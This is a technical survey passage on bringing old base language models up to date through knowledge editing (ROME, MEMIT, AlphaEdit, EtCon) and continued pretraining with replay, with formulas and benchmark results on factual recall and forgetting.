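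Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students identified at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to text ending in a range of times. But a typical passage activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. An editor therefore can't expect to find one value that holds a fact and overwrite it.

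### ROME, from prompt to new weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, avoid this problem by treating all the key activations in a block as one long vector $k$, which a matrix $W$ converts into the block's output. They write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle), and change the object with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

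The ROME paper first looks for the layer where the model recalls a fact, by running a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal, and every internal vector is recorded. The second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one recorded vector to see how much of the answer's probability comes back. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered almost half of the loss. Feed-forward blocks contributed much more to this recovery than attention blocks did. ROME therefore edits one feed-forward block, in layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of 28 in GPT-J.

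The choice of layer is less certain than this procedure suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers this tracing identifies are not always the best to edit, and *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) chose a different set of GPT-J layers after its own comparison.

The next step is to compute a key for the subject. The researchers run the model on $N$ short texts that end with the subject $s$, each with a different random prefix $x_j$, and average the activations at the subject's last token:

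$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

They then need a value $v_*$ that would produce the new answer. They find it by gradient descent, as the vector $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

$P$ stands for the original model's predictions, and $P_z$ for its predictions when $z$ replaces the block's output at the subject's last token. The prompt $p$ is for the fact being edited, and $o^*$ is the new object. The second term measures how much the model's predictions change for the prompt $p'$, which has the form "Space Needle is a". This discourages changes to what kind of thing the model predicts the subject to be.

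So far no weight has changed. The last step replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

$Wk_*$ is the block's old output for the subject, so the numerator of $\Lambda$ is the change the edit has to make. $C$ is the sum of $kk^T$ over a large sample of activations $k$ from ordinary text, and shows which directions the model already uses heavily. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other activation $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^T C^{-1} k$, which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, the output for a subject whose $k$ has a dot product of 0.1 with $k_*$ changes by a tenth as much.

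The edit is called "rank-one" because the matrix it adds is a single column times a single row. In GPT-J, each edit changes about 67 million of the 6 billion weights and takes about four seconds.

### Thousands of edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to large batches and called it MEMIT. ROME forces each new association to hold exactly. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ to $W$ that gives the smallest total squared error over old and new associations together:

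$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Each column of $K_1$ is the key for one new fact's subject. $R$ holds the differences between the outputs required for the new facts and the block's current outputs. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ (15,000 for GPT-J). Raising $\lambda$ protects existing facts better but weakens the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first computes the vector that the model should have reached by layer 8. It edits layer 3 to cover about a sixth of the distance to that vector, reruns the model, edits layer 4 to cover a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 covers the rest. In experiments, editing more layers helped the model learn the new facts and did less damage to others. Ten thousand edits to GPT-J took 7.4 hours and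 fit on one 48-gigabyte GPU.

The main test for both methods was CounterFact, a set of false statements, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow (it is in Ankara). The statements are false because true ones might already have been in the training data. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The "unrelated facts" column below gives the share of similar subjects, such as other institutions in Ankara, for which the correct answer is still more probable than the new one. Later benchmarks such as WikiBigEdit use real changes instead of false statements.

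| Model and method | Edits in the model | Success | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, unedited | 0 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT | 10,000 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% |

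A single ROME edit worked almost perfectly, but after 10,000 in a row GPT-J did no better than guessing. MEMIT still worked with 10,000 edits, though the score on unrelated facts fell by about ten points. On zsRE, a set of real facts in question form, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%, and to 89.7% on rephrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 27%. For single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, Meng, Bau and colleagues report 99.8% on the same kind of questions, 88.1% on paraphrases and no change on unrelated questions. They warn that the result on unrelated questions is not very informative, because those questions are chosen at random and damage is most likely among similar subjects.

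MEMIT is much less robust when edits are applied one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J, edited this way, declined gradually and then suffered catastrophic forgetting after about 1,400 edits. Anyone refreshing an old model would do better to collect all the changes, apply them in one batch, and start again from the original weights for the next update.

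### A new governor of Massachusetts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues carried out a small refresh of this kind, using MEMIT to write the winners of the United States elections of 8 November 2022 into GPT-J. The edits covered the House of Representatives, 35 Senate seats and 36 governorships. They had a success rate of 100%, and 94% on paraphrases. The results were available by 14 November, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release.

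Such scores don't measure whether an edit also works for the reverse of a fact, as with the governor of Massachusetts. In GPT-J's training data, the governor is Charlie Baker and Maura Healey is the state's attorney general. Healey won the 2022 election for governor. The team's triples had the form (governor, elected from, state), so Healey is the subject and Massachusetts is the object. That edit affects sentences in which her name comes first. It has little effect on how the model completes "The governor of Massachusetts is", because the key there comes from "Massachusetts" and not from "Healey". Both papers note that the reverse of a fact needs its own edit.

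Suppose a researcher makes an edit with Massachusetts as the subject and Maura Healey as the new object. The table shows the results we would expect from the mechanism.

| Prompt | Correct answer | Likely answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The governor of Massachusetts is | Maura Healey | Maura Healey |
| Massachusetts has elected as its governor | Maura Healey | Maura Healey |
| The political office that Maura Healey holds is | governor | attorney general |
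| Charlie Baker's successor as governor is | Maura Healey | a guess |
| The governor of Massachusetts belongs to the party called the | Democrats | Republicans |
| The attorney general elected in Massachusetts in 2022 is | Andrea Campbell | Maura Healey |
| In 2019, the governor of Massachusetts was | Charlie Baker | Maura Healey |

The party question fails because the model would have to recall Healey's party, and her name never appears in the prompt to trigger that memory. The last row shows an error that the unedited model would probably not have made. The triple has no date, so nothing in the edit limits it to the years after Healey took office.

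Some consequences of an edit follow without further edits. After Meng, Bau and colleagues edited GPT-J to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island was near the historic castle of Edinburgh. But when they edited it to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, it wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt and that he was born and raised in Hanover.

### Tests of implied facts

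*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for these knock-on changes. It checks whether an edit carries over to logically linked facts, to other names for the same subject and to questions that combine two facts, and whether facts that should stay the same do. The editing methods often failed. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, although the example of Blur showed that this is not reliable either. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on the questions that combine two facts. *ChainEdit* (2025), which offers a method for spreading an edit along chains of logical rules, describes logical links as the hardest category.

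MQuAKE, another benchmark, contains questions that take two, three or four steps to answer, at least one of which uses an edited fact. The most recent scores come from *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which each edited model wrote out a full answer. The table includes AlphaEdit (a successor to MEMIT) and the paper's own method, also called EtCon.

| Method | Edited fact alone | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
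|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | – | 69.1% | 36.2% | 85.4% |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4% | 13.9% | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| EtCon | 54.1% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 33.3% |

*RIPPLECOT* reports that accuracy falls as the number of steps rises. These figures don't clearly support that, because the unedited model did best on the four-step questions. EtCon kept between 35% and 40% of the unedited model's accuracy however many steps the question had. The bigger problem may be getting the model to use the edited fact in its reasoning at all.

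### Free generation

MEMIT scored almost 99% on CounterFact in 2022 and less than 1% in the table above. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Older tests only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, or give the model the correct beginning of an answer and check the next token. A model that is given "Maura" can easily predict "Healey". Older tests also often cut off the output once it is as long as the answer, so a model that gives the new fact and then takes it back still passes.

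Li and colleagues removed this help. They made 1,000 edits, one at a time, to each of two post-trained models, asked the models questions and told them to reason step by step, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the complete answers.

| Model and method | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
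| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EtCon | 69.4% | 59.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 61.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, EtCon | 73.5% | 67.1% | 70.7% |

The MEMIT figures are weak evidence about whether edits made in one large batch would hold up in free generation. Accuracy on unrelated questions also fell to nearly zero, from between 28% and 44% before the edits, so the models had broken down completely. Sequential editing had already damaged GPT-J in this way. Qwen2.5 edited with AlphaEdit broke down too, and its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 70.1 to 0.

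The results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 are better evidence of a problem with free generation itself. When Li and colleagues followed the edits with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right answers, the edited model's zsRE score rose from 18.7% to 50.4%. The same training raised an unedited Llama 3 only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the edits had evidently stored something that the model was not using in free generation.

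The older scoring is sometimes appropriate for an old base model, because many benchmarks for base models compare the probabilities of a few fixed answers. An edit that changes those probabilities will raise the score, but it is likely to help much less when a researcher wants the model to write a paragraph about Massachusetts politics.

### Edits as shortcuts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, question whether an edit teaches a model the fact. Editing methods, like adversarial attacks, search for the smallest change that produces a given output. An adversarial attack can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by altering a few pixels in a way that has no meaning to a person. The researchers suspect that edits exploit similar shortcuts, perhaps just a link between the subject's last token and the new answer. The usual tests would miss this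 because they include no questions to which the new answer is wrong.

Their main test adds the word "not". One of the facts concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother language the edit changes to English. They edited models with either the statement or its negation, then tested them with either form of the prompt. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from a version of CounterFact:

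| Statement used for the edit | Test prompt | Model answers "English" (or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Her mother language is English | Her mother language is | 98.2% |
| Her mother language is English | Her mother language is not | 69.4% |
| Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is not | 97.8% |
| Her mother language is not English | Her mother language is | 81.5% |

The other eight methods behaved similarly. This is less surprising given that these methods insert the new vector at the subject's last token, which the model processes before it reaches "is" or "is not". The same vector is therefore used in both cases, and the two can only be distinguished in later layers and tokens. An edited GPT-J might well continue "The governor of Massachusetts is not" with "Maura Healey".

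Some of this may be a general weakness of language models, which often mishandle negation even for facts from pretraining. The effect also varies by dataset. On Wiki-Counterfact, a model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to the negated prompt only 6.2% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the plain one.

A second test avoids negation by asking whether the new fact is true or false. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer for 93.4% of MEMIT's CounterFact edits, but judged only 37.3% of the same facts correctly. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model apparently still leaned towards the old facts. This result is harder to dismiss than the one from the negation test, and it fits the idea that the edit changes which word comes next but leaves much of the old knowledge in place.

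Both critical papers tested only post-trained models. A base model doesn't usually reason before it answers, so an old fact has fewer chances to resurface, but edits to a base model rely on the same mechanism.

### What newer methods repair

AlphaEdit aims to reduce damage to other facts. ROME and MEMIT keep the change to existing outputs small, whereas AlphaEdit only allows changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta k$ is zero or nearly zero for a large sample of existing activations $k$. This helps in long sequences of edits, though it did not prevent the damage to Qwen2.5. It does not obviously address shortcuts, and in the negation test AlphaEdit gave the new answer 73.1% of the time, slightly more often than MEMIT.

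EtCon addresses the problem that a model can store a new fact without using it. It first trains a few feed-forward layers on short passages of reasoning that end in the new answer, limiting how much each step can change the model's predictions. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and a program rewards those that match the new fact, use the right format, contain nothing superfluous and don't contradict themselves.

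The last two rewards turned out to be necessary. In one example, the edit changed the citizenship of the Portuguese football coach Fernando Santos to the United States. Without the reward for consistency, the old fact clearly remained in the model. Its reasoning led to Portugal, but it gave the United States as its answer and then added a correction saying that Santos was Portuguese.

EtCon's success rates of 60% to 75% are the highest in these tests but well below the near-perfect scores of 2022. Scores on paraphrases ranged from 43% to 63%. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3, success on zsRE had fallen from 73.5% to 58.2%.

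### What does not fit in a triple

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues state that their triples do not cover spatial or temporal reasoning, mathematics, linguistic knowledge or procedures. A change to a software library is mostly procedural. For pandas, one could write the triple (`DataFrame.append`, replacement, `pandas.concat`), and the edited model might then correctly complete "The replacement for DataFrame.append is". But a programmer's file may contain `sales = sales.` and never mention `DataFrame`. The key would then have to come from `sales`, and other files will use different variable names. The structure of the call also changes, because `pandas.concat` takes a list of tables as its first argument, and a triple cannot express that.

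A completely new library is even harder to add, because the model needs to learn dozens of functions, the order in which to call them and the errors they raise. ROME's second loss term can even hinder this, because it preserves the model's existing predictions about what the subject is, which are guesses when the model has never encountered the name.

News events have the same problem on a larger scale. Triples can record who developed a COVID-19 vaccine and when a regulator approved it, but they can't easily record why some countries received doses months before others or how the arguments about mandates evolved. Someone also has to list every triple in advance, including the implied ones. New words and writing habits don't fit into triples because they don't belong to any subject.

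Editing is therefore best suited to a short list of discrete facts that have changed, such as office-holders, company names and record holders. Its advantage over retrieval for these facts is that it uses none of the 2,048 tokens in the prompt.

### The text behind an edit

ROME and MEMIT need very little text, and none of it has to come from after 2022. The triples can come from a database or official election results, and a person can write the short prompt that expresses each relation. If a language model extracted the triples from news articles, the edits could put its mistakes into the weights but not its style, because triples contain no prose.

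Computing the matrix $C$ requires ordinary prose, but only to measure which directions the model's activations usually take. Meng, Bau and colleagues computed it from 100,000 activations on articles from a 1 May 2020 copy of Wikipedia. MEMIT's version for GPT-J used the same number from WikiText, an older collection of Wikipedia articles. The model being edited generates the random prefixes. ROME uses 20 by default, each five or ten tokens long. With a clean base model, these contain no assistant text either.

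The optimisation raises the probability of only the new objects, such as "Maura Healey", so a ROME or MEMIT refresh adds no leftover text. It can still change how the model writes. Fifteen volunteers compared passages from edited versions of GPT-2 XL and found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from a gentler form of fine-tuning, a difference that the automatic measure of repetition did not detect.

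EtCon lacks this advantage. The model being edited writes the reasoning passages used in the first stage, and in the main experiments that model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data is therefore assistant text, with phrases like "Let me think through this systematically". A clean base model could write the passages instead, but it may not follow the instructions for producing them. Leaving the reasoning out slightly raised success on the edited facts but sharply lowered accuracy on unrelated ones.

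The second stage is a problem even without any borrowed text, because it rewards the model for reasoning step by step, answering in a fixed format and staying concise. That is post-training by definition, so the result would no longer be a base model.

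## Continued pretraining on text from after the cutoff

Unlike knowledge editing, continued pretraining doesn't need a list of facts, because the model learns from ordinary documents. Those documents can also cover subjects that don't fit into triples, such as a new software library. The result is still a base model, but any chatbot-written text in the documents can affect its weights.

### The procedure

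A researcher first needs text with reliable dates. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that releases a new snapshot about once a month. A snapshot's date shows when a program copied the pages, so a page in a 2024 snapshot may have been written much earlier. For models trained on the Pile, the new text should start in early 2020. The Pile's newest documents date from September 2020, but its last web crawl is from early that year, and Cheng and colleagues found that Pile-trained models became worse at predicting *New York Times* articles from that point on.

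The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Pretraining usually ends with the rate at about a tenth of its peak, where the model adapts slowly. The researcher therefore raises the rate again over roughly the first 1% of the new run (re-warming) and then lets it fall:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate, $\eta_{\min}$ the final rate, $t$ the number of steps since the peak and $T$ the length of the decay. A learning rate that falls from $3\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ is at $1.65\times10^{-4}$ halfway through.

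Replay limits forgetting by mixing some of the original training data into the new text. A run of 100 billion tokens with 5% replay contains 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones. Replay is easy for the Pile models because their training data is public.

Scores can level off well before the new text runs out, so it makes sense to save checkpoints along the way and stop when scores no longer improve. The test should cover events before the cutoff, to measure forgetting, and events between the cutoff and the end of the new text, to measure learning. Questions about events after the new text ends are a useful control, because the model can't have read about them and a higher score on them must have some other cause.

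### Learning rates and replay

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, worked out part of this procedure on a clean base model. They trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia, without replay, on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection of web pages, code, books and papers. They measured average loss per token, where lower is better.

The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference, but a higher peak learning rate lowered the loss on SlimPajama and raised it on the Pile. The loss also jumped when the team raised the rate and resumed training on the Pile itself, so forgetting comes partly from the higher rate and not only from the new content.

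Raising the learning rate may not be worthwhile in a short refresh. A run with a constant rate did best on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens and fell behind later. But the other runs spread their decay over 240 billion tokens, so their rates were still high at that stage. A decay fitted to a short run might have done better than the constant rate.

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, then added replay. They used models of 405 million and about 10 billion parameters that they had first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. These are the smaller model's final losses:

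| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| Pile only | 2.17 | 2.70 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| Same, with 1% replay | 2.26 | 2.50 |
| Same, with 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| Same, with 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| Both together, from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 |

Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.27. Replaying 3 billion tokens, or 1%, removed two-thirds of that rise without measurably raising the loss on SlimPajama. The 10-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. With 5% replay, its average loss over the two collections was within 0.02 of that of a model trained from scratch on both, and the update used half as many tokens as training from scratch.

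A model needs more replay when the new text differs more from the old. When the new text was German, the small model's loss on the Pile rose by 1.39, and it took 25% replay to reduce that rise to 0.16. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a later multilingual experiment, found that 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but 50% replay was a worse one. An English refresh of a mostly English model should need much less replay.

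Ibrahim's team measured loss and ran standard benchmarks, but did not ask the models about events after 2020. The experiments therefore show that a model trained on the Pile can learn from a large new dataset without forgetting the old one, but not that it learns about those events.

### A decade of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated updates can keep a model current for a decade. They collected 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024 and trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on them in order. In the longest runs, 110 of the 440 billion tokens came from the first snapshot, which left about 3 billion for each later one. For comparison, they also trained a new model from scratch roughly every two years. Those seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, which took 2.6 times as much computation as one of the longest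 runs.

The most successful runs drew half of each month's tokens from older snapshots and lowered the peak learning rate over the months. On general web text, these runs matched or beat the retrained models on almost every measure. Among runs that returned to the same peak every month, a peak of $10^{-4}$ worked best, a thirtieth of the rate in the initial training. Gupta's and Ibrahim's teams had returned to roughly the original peak, but they made one large update instead of many small ones.

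Replay did not help everywhere. The next table gives log-perplexity (loss) on text from about the same date as the latest training snapshot. The values are relative to a model trained from scratch on all the snapshots up to July 2024, so zero means as good as that model and lower is better.

| Test text | No replay | Half replay | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.057 |
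| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.028 |

For PyTorch, which appeared in 2016 and has changed quickly, replaying snapshots from before that year wastes training. Old snapshots remain useful for NumPy, which is much older, and for mathematics, which changes slowly. A researcher who wants GPT-J to write current pandas code should probably replay only a small amount of old code, since so much of it uses `append`, but could replay more of the Pile's mathematics.

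These runs also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the updates closed on general web text, using log-perplexity as the score and the July 2024 model as the current one. In the 3-billion-parameter runs that used as many tokens as that model, with half replay and a falling peak learning rate, checkpoints were on average 0.171 worse than the July 2024 model on text from later months. They were 0.055 worse on the month they had just trained on, so the updates closed about two-thirds of the gap. This estimate for predicting text doesn't carry over to answering questions. Li, Armandpour and colleagues tried to score accuracy on dated tests, but the results at this scale were mostly noise.

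In their Wikipedia test, a model often knew the facts from a given month best after training on snapshots from years later, even without replay, possibly because Common Crawl is slow to pick up new versions of articles. A researcher who wants a model to know about 2023 may therefore do better with a snapshot from 2025, though the later snapshot probably contains more chatbot text.

### Six models and questions from the news

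The most direct evidence on recent events comes from a larger study, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026). It updated six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Five had a cutoff of December 2023, and Gemma's was August 2024. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of Common Crawl pages rated for educational value, and dated from March 2024 (mid-August for Gemma) to June 2025. The main runs used 6 billion tokens with the highest ratings, and others used 40 billion tokens with a slightly lower rating threshold.

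The questions came from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) introduced. A program turns each day's news into true-or-false and four-option questions. With a December 2023 cutoff, the benchmark had about 25,000 questions on earlier events and 9,700 on later ones.

The main score is macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision $P$ (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall $R$ (how many of the questions with that answer it finds):

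$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. A model that answers "true" to everything on a balanced true/false test has an accuracy of 50%, but its F1 is 0.67 for "true" and 0 for "false", so its macro-F1 is 0.33.

The table gives the change in macro-F1 after continued pretraining. The last column covers events from after the new text ended.

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Before cutoff | After cutoff | After the new text |
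|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | about 555 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1,870 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 3 1B | about 2,000 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| OLMo2-1B | about 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 2,800 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.049 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |
| Mean | | +0.027 | +0.043 | +0.028 |

The mean gain on events after the cutoff, 0.043, was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but small, and much of it was probably not memory of particular events. The models gained 0.028 on events that they could not have read about, and subtracting this leaves about 0.015. Subtracting the gain on events before the cutoff instead leaves about the same. These subtractions are crude, partly because the models could also have learned older facts from the new text.

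A model can improve in at least two ways on events that its training text doesn't cover. More recent background, such as who holds office or which companies are in trouble, can help it make better guesses about next month's news, which is a real benefit of a refresh. The model can also get better at the format. Gemma's macro-F1 on true-or-false questions after the cutoff rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%, so a good part of the macro-F1 gain came from giving a more even mix of true and false answers.

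The researchers chose the best learning rate for each model, apparently using the same questions they used to measure the gains, which may have inflated the gains a little. But they also updated three Qwen3 models without searching for the best learning rate, and those models gained 0.028 to 0.054 after an assumed cutoff of December 2023.

These results don't measure how much of the gap continued pretraining closes, because the comparison did not include a similar model trained from scratch on the newer text. Öncel and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Luu and colleagues that continued pretraining recovered only a fraction of what fine-tuning on labelled examples from the right period achieved, which suggests modest expectations.

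### Answers gained and lost

A small average gain can hide large changes in both directions. Öncel and colleagues counted how many questions each model newly got right (acquisition) and how many it newly got wrong (forgetting). Across 191 measurements with different models and settings, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{forgetting} = 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025.$$

A model that gains correct answers to 15% of the questions would therefore lose correct answers to 11.5%, for a net gain of 3.5 points. For each additional correct answer, the model loses about 0.6 of an old one, and if it gains less than about 6%, it loses more than it gains. No setting combined a large gain with almost no loss.

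However, some of the lost answers were only guesses. OLMo2-1B scored 54% on true-or-false questions from after the cutoff, where chance is 50%, so many of its right answers must have been guesses. Any training that changes its guesses will turn some right answers into wrong ones and vice versa. The counts are also somewhat uncertain. For OLMo2-7B on the same kind of questions, they imply an accuracy gain of 12 points, but the reported accuracies rise by 9.

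Each model's average over 13 standard tests of general ability changed by no more than one point. The largest loss was on a test of common-sense knowledge, where the OLMo2 models dropped six or seven points.

### Settings for a short run

The recommended learning rate of about $3\times10^{-5}$ comes from Gemma, the only model on which the team tried many rates. At higher rates, Gemma's performance on news questions eventually collapsed, even as its average on the standard tests kept rising. OLMo2-1B did best at $10^{-6}$, and at $2.6\times10^{-5}$ its average ended slightly below where it started. A researcher working with Pythia should therefore treat $3\times10^{-5}$ as one of several rates to compare, using questions that are not in the final test.

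More text made little difference. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, 40 billion tokens gave the same scores as 6 billion, and only OLMo2-1B improved, from 0.49 to 0.51. Training Gemma on the 6-billion-token set seven times did not help either. This is one reason some researchers rewrite documents instead of repeating them. Performance levelled off within the first third of training in the two models whose checkpoints the team examined, or after about 2 billion tokens if the run used the smaller set.

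Training on fewer tokens exposes the model to less of the assistant text that filtering misses. If 1% of the filtered tokens are assistant text, 40 billion tokens would contain 400 million tokens of it, while 2 billion would contain only 20 million. However, a model with six years to catch up on may take longer to level off.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers another safeguard. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$:

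$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the bottleneck between LoRA's two matrices, and $\alpha$ scales the change. ROME's edits have rank one and affect a single layer, whereas the team used ranks of up to 256 in attention and feed-forward blocks. On events after the cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.484 before the update and 0.540 after full training. With LoRA, it scored 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. On Gemma, high ranks matched or slightly beat full training.

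LoRA took about as long as full training but needed less memory. For alignment experiments, its main advantage is that the update stays separate from the original weights. Researchers can run the same experiment with and without the update, and remove it if it shows too much chatbot influence.

### After post-training

Alignment researchers usually post-train their base model, so the benefit of a refresh has to last through that stage. Öncel and colleagues put original and refreshed versions of two models through the same training on demonstrations and preferences. The refreshed OLMo2-7B kept its advantage on events after the cutoff, scoring 59% on true-or-false questions, compared with 52% for the original, and 46% on multiple choice, compared with 45%.

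The researchers describe the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, but its detailed scores are mixed. With a refresh at $10^{-5}$, multiple choice rose from 41% to 48% while true-or-false fell from 56% to 54%. With a refresh at $10^{-6}$, the scores were 42% and 53%, so no effect of the refresh was visible by the end. A researcher can't assume that a refreshed base model will still be more up to date after it is turned into an assistant.

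### Old pages in new crawls

None of these six models received deliberate replay, yet five of them improved on events from before their cutoff, probably because new crawls contain many old pages. In the Common Crawl snapshots that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30–40% of the addresses were new. The rest had appeared in earlier crawls, sometimes with different content. FineWeb-Edu removes duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so the new data includes pages that a model probably saw in its original training, and training on them has the same effect as mixing in old data.

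Removing every repeated page to concentrate on new knowledge would take away this protection, and it can also lower the quality of the text. The FineWeb paper reports that the pages left after removing duplicates across snapshots contained more advertising and badly formatted text than the pages removed.

This natural replay would protect a Pile-trained model less well, because the Pile also contains code, scientific papers, court opinions and chat logs, and an educational selection of web pages repeats little of that. Adding deliberate replay from the Pile is sensible, and Ibrahim's results suggest that 1% to 5% would prevent most of the forgetting. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), still rates replay as competitive for continued pretraining, even though it requires storing old data. The Pile is also clean, whereas an old address in a 2025 crawl may lead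 to a page that someone has since rewritten with a chatbot.

### Does lighter training leave more room to learn?

In the six-model comparison, models with fewer original training tokens per parameter generally learned more. If this holds at even lower ratios, it is encouraging for the old base models. Pythia-12B and GPT-NeoX-20B were trained on about 25 tokens per parameter and GPT-J on 67, compared with 555 for OLMo2-7B.

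Other research also suggests that longer pretraining can make a model harder to update. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that as pretraining advances, models draw on a narrower range of their internal memory sources and become worse at learning and retaining new facts. Making the inactive sources more active improved learning, which suggests that the narrowing is part of the cause. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make later forgetting more severe. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), models with over 100 million parameters eventually lost the ability to adapt efficiently to new text. Larger models reached that point later, so the number of tokens has to be judged against the model's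 size.

But the evidence from the six models is weak. The correlation of −0.63 is not significant with so few models (p ≈ 0.16), and Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern. In both the OLMo2 and Llama 3.2 families, the larger model learned more with the same number of original training tokens, so size could explain the result as well as training can. Qwen3 fits even worse. Its 1.7-billion-parameter version was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter, and still gained 0.034 after its assumed cutoff, while Llama 3.2 1B, with a third as many tokens per parameter, got worse.

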